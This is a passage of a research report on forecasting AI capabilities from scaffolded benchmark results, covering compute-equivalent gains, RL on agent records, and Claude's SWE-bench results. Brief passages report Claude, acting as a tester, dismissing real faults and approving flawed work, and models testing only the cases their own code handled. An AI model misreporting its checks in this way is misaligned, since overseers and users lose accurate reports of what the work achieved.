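A CEG also goes out of date, because people keep finding better ways to use an old model. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast the gains grow. They were working on risk assessment for SaferAI and had in mind models that are openly released or stolen, because whoever holds the weights can keep adding tools and scaffolds without changing them. They extended Davidson and colleagues' data but got only very rough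 rates, and concluded mainly that the data were insufficient and that better forecasts would need experiments. Evidence was still thin in 2026, when Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that he knew of one main estimate for the yearly rate of improvement after initial training. That estimate was a factor of 3 from Anthropic's safety policy, which Anthropic called informal and did not explain.

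### How much training an extra unit of inference replaces

LATS and the verifier both got their gains by using more inference compute on every answer. In a 2023 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson had already described this as a tradeoff in which a developer can reach the same performance with less training and more inference. The published cases allow a rough estimate of the exchange rate. The last column of this table, calculated from the other two, gives the training compute that each tenfold increase in inference replaced.

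| Case | Increase in inference | Equivalent increase in training compute | Per tenfold inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS on HumanEval | 80× | above 10× | above 3.4× |
| Verifier on school maths | 200× | above 26× | above 4.1× |
| AlphaCode, more samples | 1,000× | above 100× | above 4.6× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 10–20× | about 3× | about 2.4–3.2× |

AlphaCode attempts programming contest problems by writing many programs and filtering them with the example tests in each problem. Its 300-million-parameter version did better with a million samples per problem than its 9-billion-parameter version did with a thousand.

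The Claude figures come from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg. Ho and Berg estimated the CEG of reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. For OpenAI's models, they fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against training compute and found the compute at which the curve reached the score of o1, the first reasoning model. They then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The CEG was about 9 on a set of PhD-level science questions. Across the model pairs and benchmarks they tried, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

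Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to split this gain in two, because Anthropic offers the same model with and without extended thinking. On a logarithmic scale, about half the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with thinking switched off, and the other half came from the longer answers that extended thinking produces. A CEG of 10 therefore divides into a factor of about 3 from training and about 3 from inference. The split is rough, because Ho and Berg had to assume that 3.7 is simply 3.5 with reasoning training added, and because 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 even without extended thinking.

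A forecaster shouldn't treat 3 or 4 as a constant, because three of the four rates are lower bounds from favourable benchmarks, even though the four are closer together than one might expect. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) reports from earlier work that the best balance between training and inference varies with model size and task difficulty. Tree searches help most with weaker models and harder problems.

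Beyond some point, more inference compute may not substitute for training. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) gave models without reasoning training an order of magnitude more inference compute and found that they could not match models with that training. More training compute may also fail to substitute for a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows, under an unproven but standard type of assumption in complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that are beyond every model in a class limited to short reasoning. For such problems, more training compute does not help unless the model can also reason for longer. In that paper's experiments, models trained to imitate a scaffolded model of their own size performed worse than it did, but larger ones could narrow or close the gap.

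A scaffolded small model may also need more computation per answer than a larger one. The 6-billion-parameter model with its verifier used 200 times its normal inference computation, about seven times what the 175-billion-parameter model uses for one answer. A larger model moves much of that computation into a training run, which the developer does only once.

### From compute to months

Effective training compute combines the raw amount of computation with improvements in algorithms and data that let developers get more from it. Suppose it grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a new model has gᵗ times the effective compute of model N. It should match N's scaffolded score with a minimal scaffold when gᵗ equals the scaffold's CEG, and taking logarithms gives

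lead time in years = ln(CEG) / ln(g).

The conversion is this report's own arithmetic, not a published estimate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 15. A CEG of 5 then corresponds to a wait of about 7 months, a CEG of 10 to about 10 months, and a CEG of 20 to about 13 months. The wait grows with the logarithm of the CEG, so quadrupling the CEG from 5 to 20 less than doubles the wait.

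The fivefold rate agrees with Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020. The ten-month result changes little across Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×, from about 11 months at 4× to a little under 10 at 6×.

The threefold rate is much less certain. It was the central estimate from Ho and colleagues in 2024, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× in 2025. Later estimates that Ho collected for Epoch AI include 6× and 16×. Ho's best guess in February 2026 was 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he warned that it might change from day to day. The table keeps compute growth at 5× and gives the lead time in months.

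| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | g | CEG of 5 | CEG of 10 | CEG of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3× | 15 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 10× | 50 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 50× | 250 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

With Ho's best guess, the ten-month lead shrinks to seven. Some estimates are higher than any in the table. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level of capability. Its rate is probably the wrong one for this purpose, because a model that catches up can learn from the outputs of stronger models, which the first model to reach a new level can't do.

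Uncertainty about the CEG can matter even more than uncertainty about g. Step-by-step prompting had a CEG of about 9 in one of two sets of comparisons and around 1.4 in the other. With g at 15, a CEG of 9 corresponds to nearly ten months and a CEG of 1.4 to about six weeks.

The two growth rates are also not independent, although the formula multiplies them as if they were. Ho describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Part of the apparent yearly progress in algorithms therefore comes from running the same algorithms at a larger scale, and would slow down if compute growth did. Such a slowdown is plausible because longer training runs have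 contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year to compute growth, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach their longest sensible duration, about nine months, by around 2027. Without that factor, and with algorithmic progress unchanged, a CEG of 10 would be worth about 12 months instead of 10.

The formula counts from the time when model N's effective compute was at the frontier, which may be well before anyone built the scaffold. If engineers find a scaffold with a CEG of 10 eight months after the model's release, only about two months of warning remain. In the LATS comparison there was no warning, because GPT-4 was already available. Companies also release models at intervals, so the first model to pass the required level may arrive later than the formula gives and exceed that level by a wide margin.

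### When the successor uses no more compute

If a company trains a successor with the same compute and the same methods, g is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the formula is undefined. With the same compute, the successor can still be better if the methods improve, but then the forecast depends entirely on a sudden improvement that the average rate may not describe.

OpenAI's GPT-5, the best-known example, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on reasoning training for a smaller model. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million in initial training and $2 million in later training. The new methods could match its performance with $20 million in initial training and the same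 $2 million in later training.

A forecaster who looked only at compute would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5. Adding an average rate of algorithmic progress would have correctly predicted an improvement but underestimated its size. A single change in method that cuts the compute needed tenfold is as large as the CEG of LATS, so one release could cancel a scaffold's lead that the formula puts at ten months. Before that change, the formula could have been too optimistic, because its average rate included progress that had not yet happened.

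GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is at most about 1.6× growth a year, far below the 5× for the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. If compute grows 1.6× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year, a CEG of 10 equals about 18 months of progress. If algorithms instead improve at Ho's 10× a year, it equals about 10 months. The original ten-month figure can therefore be right even if both of the growth rates used to calculate it are wrong.

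### A two-year estimate from prices

Gundlach and colleagues use prices instead of training compute. They take results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of agents on tasks such as web research, programming and reproducing scientific results. On most benchmarks the leaderboard has a scaffold made for that benchmark and a general one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals about two years of falling prices.

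This is the lead-time formula with prices in place of compute (ln(100)/ln(10) = 2), and it is just as sensitive to the yearly rate. *The Price of Progress*, an earlier paper by Gundlach and others, gives a lower rate for algorithms alone. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between companies, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, a hundredfold saving would be worth a little over four years. A saving also doesn't imply that the next model will score higher. If a scaffold reaches 40% accuracy for $1 instead of $100, the current model could already reach 40% at the higher price.

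The results also depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that they measured all their results against one general scaffold, and that many of the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. Likewise, a more efficient baseline could make the hundredfold saving disappear. The general scaffold is not known to be a good stand-in for a minimal one, and the specialised scaffolds may fit their benchmarks so closely that the savings would not carry over to other work.

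Their other prominent result is that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do. They first used each agent's cost and benchmark to predict its accuracy, measured on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. This accounted for about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding the scaffold's identity improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity.

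That order of steps may favour the scaffolds. Stronger models usually cost more per token, so accounting for price before the model may attribute some of the model's effect to price. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so a generally good scaffold can't be distinguished from one that happens to suit its benchmark. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the analysis under the guidance of the researchers, who describe it as a first pass. In Liu and Han's controlled coding runs, by contrast, changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold. The two results are compatible if scaffolds matter more for web research and scientific work than for software repair, or if the leaderboard's general scaffold was weak.

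A more basic problem for any conversion into time is that changing the scaffold can change how models rank. In the leaderboard data for GAIA, two models picked at random kept the same order in both scaffolds only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the models that did best in the benchmark's own scaffold tended to do worse than the others in Claude Code. A scaffold that reorders models has no single compute-equivalent gain. Forecasters would have to measure its gain again for each model, and the lead time calculated from one company's model could be wrong for another's.

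## How scaffolded results are trained into the next model

The lead-time formula treats the next model's progress as independent of the scaffold. Developers can also reach a scaffolded score more directly by running the current model in a scaffold, keeping the successful attempts, and training the next model to produce them without the scaffold. Where they do this, the forecast is based on a causal link between the scaffolded results and the next model's capability, as well as on a trend.

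### Sampling, checking and training

In the web shop example, one of eight attempts fixed the discount bug without breaking refunds, and the scaffold submitted that patch. A developer could also keep the full record of the successful attempt, with its searches, commands and edits, and use it in a loop:

1. The current model attempts many training tasks inside the scaffold, several times each.
2. A checker, such as a set of tests or a known answer, marks each attempt right or wrong.
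3. The developer keeps the successful records and can strip out the scaffold's extra instructions.
4. Further training makes the model more likely to take the same steps when it sees only the task.
5. The improved model starts the next round, in which it may solve tasks that defeated the earlier one.

The loop works even when the model usually fails. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the earlier pass@5 calculation generalises to

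pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.1 on each of k = 20 independent attempts, all the attempts fail with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so pass@20 is about 0.88. Given 1,000 such tasks, a user who runs the model once on each gets about 100 solutions, while a developer who runs it 20 times on each gets at least one solution to about 880 and can train on those solutions.

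An average success rate can hide tasks that the model never solves. If the model solves half the tasks 20% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is 10%, but its pass@20 is only 49%. More sampling would produce no successes on the second half.

The developer also needs a reliable way to find the two or so correct attempts among the twenty. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and one wrong attempt in ten. At p = 0.1, it keeps 2 correct and 1.8 wrong attempts on average, so nearly half the training examples are wrong. At p = 0.01, about nine in ten are wrong. The checker therefore does the most harm on the hardest tasks, where a scaffold's extra successes are most valuable.

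Tests that a model writes for its own patches can be much worse than this. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.8% of the repairs accepted by such tests were correct before training and 41.7% after, so most were still wrong. Work with no tests, such as visual design, is even harder to check. The Anthropic engineer who built the application-writing scaffold watched Claude, acting as a tester, find real faults, then dismiss them and approve the work. Scaffolded results should carry over into training best where checks are strict and easy to run, as in games, mathematics and well-tested software.

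### From Go to written reasoning

The best-known version of the loop comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, has a neural network that suggests moves. A search program uses the network to explore many continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. AlphaGo Zero plays against itself using this search, and the network learns to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the winner. The improved network then makes the search stronger. Because the rules of Go determine who won, the program can score each finished game without error.

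*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means about ten expected wins for each loss. The paper's program was rated 5,185 with search, and its network alone was rated 3,055. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. Two years later, a network alone played almost as well as that earlier program did with search, much as the level reading predicts. The comparison is loose because the two programs had different designs and training. Search also added 2,130 points to the newer network's rating, so the gap between bare and assisted play remained very large.

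Anthony, Tian and Barber published a similar loop in 2017 for the board game Hex. They called it expert iteration, with the slow search as the expert and the network as its apprentice. In 2022 Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to language models with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). Their model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the correct answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. The hint worked like a scaffold, since the model had it when producing training examples but not when it later answered new questions. However, checking the final answer was less reliable than scoring a game by the rules of Go, because faulty reasoning can still reach a correct answer.

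### Reinforcement learning inside the scaffold

Developers of coding agents now routinely use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task several times, and the checker's result for each attempt becomes a reward. Training makes the steps in better attempts more likely and the steps in worse attempts less likely. When the attempts run inside a scaffold, the model learns to call tools, read their output and recover from errors, as well as to write the final answer.

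Reinforcement learning on groups of attempts only works if some attempts do better than others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates how often a group of eight attempts gives the model nothing to learn from because all eight pass or all eight fail. This happens 43% of the time when each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 66% of the time when the chance is 5%. A scaffold that raised the chance from 5% to 30% would cut the share of these groups to about 6%.

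Mehta and colleagues avoided much of the waste by giving partial credit. An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements earned 0.25, but one that broke existing behaviour earned nothing. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open-weight model, on 1,700 tasks in a minimal shell loop. Its score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of adding features to existing software, rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. Before training, most of its failures were near misses, and the median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On the tasks it newly solved, the trained model no longer dropped requirements, broke old features or tested only the cases its own code handled. Elaborate scaffolds use planner and tester agents to catch the same mistakes. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks, and each benchmark score comes from a single run.

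*CodeMidas* (2026) reports a similar result with a different set of training environments, with the model's score on DeepSWE rising from 10.0% to 21.7%. The model's attempts also grew longer during training, so some of the improvement may come from more computation per attempt. That explanation fits Kimi less well, because its median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 to 98.

Mohsin and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the behaviour of a search scaffold. The scaffold tries different kinds of repair in different parts of the code. It runs each test the model writes with and without the patch, and gives no credit to a test that passes both times. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the scaffold solved 52.8% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Making eight ordinary attempts at each task and using a selector to choose among them solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps.

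They then fine-tuned the model on records from this and other search procedures, using 230 of the tasks. Next, they trained it with RL, rewarding correct patches and tests that caught wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of the other 270 tasks the model solved with the same scaffold before and after training.

| Stage | One attempt | Eight attempts, model's tests choose | Eight attempts, any correct |
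|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 33.5 | 46.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 35.2 | 38.5 | 51.1 |
| After RL | 43.0 | 50.5 | 60.7 |

After training, the model solved more tasks in one attempt than it had previously solved with eight attempts and a selector. Its single-attempt score rose three-quarters of the way to the old pass@8. Pass@8 also rose by 14 points, so training did more than make the model reliable on tasks it could already solve. But the researchers had used all 500 tasks to design the method, so the 270 tasks were not entirely fresh. The trained model still completed no tasks on DeepSWE.

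Self-checking can also be trained separately. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained a model to write tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the correct fix is applied. After imitating a teacher had begun to give diminishing returns, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 22.6 points, to 62.2%.

Commercial developers disclose less about their training. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks and trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows through compaction.

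Developers can even include records in the initial training of a new model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model (one that has had only initial training) whose data included tool-use records from the developer's own RL runs. In one comparison, a base model trained with such agent data was more stable during later RL and reached a higher level than one trained without it.

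### Rare successes or new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether RL teaches a model anything it could not already find through repeated sampling. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school maths problems the original model had solved, they found a valid solution for 24 of 25.

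If this account is complete, RL mostly turns pass@k into pass@1. Sampling the current model would then show in advance which tasks training can make reliable, which supports the task reading. The level reading would predict poorly when k is large. Across six RL methods, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the original's pass@256, so a forecast of the trained model's single-attempt score based on 256 attempts with a perfect selector would have been too high by that amount.

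Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that RL mainly reinforces behaviour already latent in the base model. If so, scaffolds and later training draw on the same latent ability. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) also supports this view, reporting that standard RL lowered pass@128 by 2 to 4 points in three comparisons.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but attribute it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise it, but does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.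 When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has become able to solve some new problems.

Limited evidence suggests that RL gives tool-using agents new abilities. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model 64 attempts at questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. After RL, the model solved five questions out of 100 that it had not solved before, and lost one. When it was instead trained to imitate expert records on the same training questions, it gained three and lost seven. On maths problems outside the training data, RL gained three and lost three, so changes of this size can arise by chance.

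A model can also gain what looks like a new ability by becoming more reliable at old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that success rates shrink exponentially as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 70% of the time, it completes the whole task in about 0.08% of attempts and has only a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds in 12% of attempts and almost always at least once in 64. The original pass@64 would not have shown how close the model was to this ability, although a scaffold that checked each step might have.

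The gains from RL also depend on what the model has practised. In controlled tests, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL did not improve pass@128 on problems like those in the initial training. It did improve results on longer problems, provided that the RL tasks were just beyond what the model could already do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that RL can raise pass@k when applied directly to a model still in its initial training. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), models trained on their own solutions, written with several different strategies, before RL. Their average pass@64 reached 48.1%, compared with 44.2% for RL alone and 45.7% for self-taught reasoning followed by RL.

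Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tries to reconcile the results by asking whether the model ever produces a complete solution before RL begins. Qu taught small models two operations on strings of digits, then tested them on problems that combined the two. Qwen3-1.7B performed each operation perfectly but never solved a combined problem in 64 attempts, and it still solved none after RL. After 100 worked examples of combinations, it solved 6% on the first attempt, and RL raised that to 45%. Gemma-3-1B also scored zero on the test problems before RL, but RL raised its score to 48%. It had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which was enough for RL to begin improving it.

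These are toy tasks, but they suggest that a scaffold's result is most informative when the scaffold produces a few complete solutions and the bare model produces none, because training then has something to reward. The next model may then score well above the scaffolded model, so the scaffolded score would be closer to a floor than to a prediction. If no scaffold produces a success, pass/fail RL has nothing to reward, and progress has to come from partial credit, demonstrations or a better base model. Most of these experiments also hold the base model fixed. A real successor may have a new one, and what can be sampled from its predecessor doesn't limit what it can learn.

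### Gains that training can copy

Search, retries, planning and self-checking all leave records that a model can learn from. After fine-tuning, Mohsin and colleagues' model tried an average of 1.98 different places in the code per task, up from 1.41, without a scaffold directing it to spread its attempts. A model can also learn to write a plan before it starts and to run checks before it finishes. It may still use many tokens on planning and checking, but after training it no longer needs outside software to organise the work.

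Other gains depend on things the weights can't contain. A model can learn to look up an exchange rate or consult a customer's records, but training can't give it tomorrow's rate or access to the records. McAteer makes a similar point about permissions, which no longer limit an agent if the agent itself decides when they apply. A scaffold's advantage from live data, access rights or outside records should therefore persist with the next model unless the minimal scaffold also provides them.

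Gains from hints written for one benchmark may predict the next model's score on that benchmark but not its general ability. Suppose a prompt warns that the tests expect dates in an unusual format. A developer can train the next model on similar tasks until it uses that format unprompted, and its benchmark score will rise. But the model will be no better at writing software for users who want dates in another format.

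Some gains from scaffolding can be partly trained into the next model. With compaction, for example, a model can learn what to keep when it summarises a long session, but software still has to trigger the summary and replace the old text. A successor trained for compaction may do poorly in a minimal scaffold that doesn't provide it.

### Training in one scaffold and working in another

Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested how well such training carries over. The models they examined included two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder on records of repairs in the SWE-agent scaffold. The fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 40.2% and the 7-billion-parameter version's from 1.8% to 15.2%.

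Shibaev and colleagues then gave the models other work on Django, the source of 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task was to write a missing function from its description. The models did this both in SWE-agent, with a limit of ten steps, and from a single prompt that contained the relevant file. The table gives the percentage of functions that passed Django's tests.

| Model | In SWE-agent | Single prompt |
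|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 39.6 | 66.6 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved both models' performance in the scaffold they had trained in. Without that scaffold, the larger model barely improved and the smaller one almost stopped working, often because it wrapped its answer in the tags that an agent would use. The larger model also did worse than its original at completing half-written functions (55.2% against 60.2%) and repairing broken ones (40.1% against 47.4%). Across seven fine-tuned models from several teams, performance declined in 18 of 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench. Format errors caused 47% of the failures that fine-tuning introduced, and the rest were coding mistakes. Each comparison rests on a single run, so small differences are unreliable.

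Kimi, by contrast, also improved in two scaffolds it had never trained in. Mehta and colleagues had trained it only in their shell loop. In Terminus 2 it scored 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with a published 67.4% for the original model. In Claude Code it completed 5 of 20 very long programming tasks, up from 1. Kimi is far larger than the SWE-agent-LM models, and it learned through RL rather than imitation. The training method may matter, because the only model with more gains than losses in Shibaev and colleagues' comparison, DeepSWE-Preview, was also trained with RL. But all of Kimi's tests were agent tasks, so they don't show whether its training would have helped with a single prompt.

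The minimal scaffold used for forecasting has to suit the task. A scaffolded score on software repair may predict how well the next model repairs software in a simple shell loop, but be a poor guide to how well it writes a function from one prompt.

### Parts that developers removed

Developers see the result of this process when a new model arrives and they find out which parts of the scaffold they can delete. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, scaffolds encode assumptions about what Claude can't do alone, and these go out of date as models improve. McAteer reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the team had recently deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model.

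The engineer with the application-writing scaffold said that, with Opus 4.5, the scaffold divided each project into "sprints" of one feature each. Before every sprint, the coding agent and the testing agent agreed on what would count as finished. With Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the sprints and tested only at the end of a build. The new model worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program, but testing still found serious gaps, including a record button that captured no sound and clips that users could not drag along the timeline.

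The engineer's first attempt cut the scaffold back drastically and could not match the original's results, so later attempts removed one part at a time. When a part could be removed without hurting the results, the engineer allows that the new model may have learned to do what the part did, or that the part may never have helped much.

McAteer describes a cycle in which developers train a model inside a scaffold, the model learns to do what the scaffold did, and engineers delete the redundant parts. Anthropic's experience fits this cycle, but its account doesn't establish how Opus 4.6 learned to manage long projects. The ability may have come from records of scaffolded work, other training data, or general improvements in planning and the use of long contexts. The old scaffold would be a cause only in the first case.

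## Scaffolded scores compared with later models' scores

Published benchmark scores allow a broader check of what new models can do without a scaffold than deleting part of one in a single product. Some developers report a model's score with and without extra scaffolding, and later models are then run on the same test in a simple loop. The table lists nine such cases. BrowseComp-Plus tests research in a fixed collection of documents, ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles on coloured grids, and FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems.

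All scores are percentages. A dash in the third column means the case has no comparable minimal-scaffold score for model N. The last column lists differences between the older and newer measurements that could have affected the match.

| Benchmark | Model N | Minimal-scaffold score | Scaffolded score and date | First later match with a minimal scaffold | Lead time | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
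| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7 | 70.3, Feb 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7 | 3 months | task set, tools |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 80.2, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9 | 6 months | none known |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2 | 82.0, Sept 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, 93.9 | about 6 months | prompt, inference |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4 | 67.2, Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 67.6 | none | none known |
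| Anthropic's internal search test | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 66.5, Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 74.8 | none | none known |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Johan Land's system | – | 72.9, Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6 (doubtful) | days | inference |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Google's AI co-mathematician | – | 48, May 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6, or an earlier model | 4 months at most | task set |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 46.7, about Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 51.1 | none | scaffold |
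| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9, Sept 2026 | open | open | – |

### Three Claude releases on SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench cases are the easiest to compare because Anthropic measured all three in much the same way. Its simple scaffold gave the model a shell and a tool that edits files by replacing text. For a second, "high compute" score, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and threw out any patch that broke the tests visible in the repository. A scoring model then picked one of the remaining patches without using the hidden tests.

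This procedure raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 63.7% to 70.3%, according to the announcement of 24 February 2025 reprinted in Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red*. Both figures leave out 11 of the 500 tasks, which did not run properly on Anthropic's systems. Counting those 11 as failures lowers the 63.7% to 62.3%.

Anthropic launched Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, according to MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025), which makes the lead time 87 days. Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on all 500 tasks in the simple scaffold. The change of task set can't explain the match, because even if Sonnet 4 solved all 11 extra tasks, it must have solved about 72.1% of the other 489. The scaffold had also shrunk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* explains that the new models no longer used 3.7's planning tool.

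With parallel attempts and selection, Sonnet 4 scored 80.2% and the larger Opus 4 scored 79.4%. The first model to match both scores without this scaffolding was Opus 4.5, which scored 80.9% in November 2025. The best rival model in Anthropic's comparison, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, scored 77.9%. Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4's scaffolded score by only 0.7 points, or fewer than four tasks. If it had scored one point lower, the lead time would have been more than eight months instead of six.

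The same sensitivity appears with Sonnet 4.5, which Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) covered on 29 September 2025. Anthropic reported 77.2% in the simple scaffold and 82.0% with selection. Opus 4.6 fell just short of 82.0% in February 2026. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives its score as 80.8%, or 81.42% with a changed prompt and an average over 25 trials. Claude Mythos Preview, run at maximum reasoning effort, reached 93.9% in spring 2026, a figure given in *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation. Another company's model may have passed 82.0% sooner, which would shorten the lead time.

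Extra inference doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's parallel-attempt score. According to Anthropic's figures in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5 at medium effort equalled Sonnet 4.5's single-attempt score with 76% fewer output tokens, and at high effort beat it with 48% fewer. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from running the parallel attempts inside the new model.

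### Whether the trend would have done as well

All three scaffolded scores came fairly close to the next model's score, but SWE-bench scores were rising anyway. A simple alternative forecast is to extend a straight line through the two latest minimal-scaffold scores to the next release date. The trend figures below are calculated from Anthropic's scores, starting with the 49% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in October 2024. The figure used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 62.3%, its score on all 500 tasks, because the other scores also cover all 500.

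| Forecast made from | Model to be forecast | Scaffolded score | Trend | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Sonnet 4 | 70.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 77.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 82.0 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

The scaffolded scores were off by 2.2 points on average, and the straight-line trend by 4.6. Nearly all of that difference comes from Sonnet 4.5, where the trend was 11 points too high. A forecaster would have had reason to distrust a straight line, because progress usually slows as scores approach 100%. An S-shaped curve through the same two data points gives about 84.5%, which is still off by 7 points.

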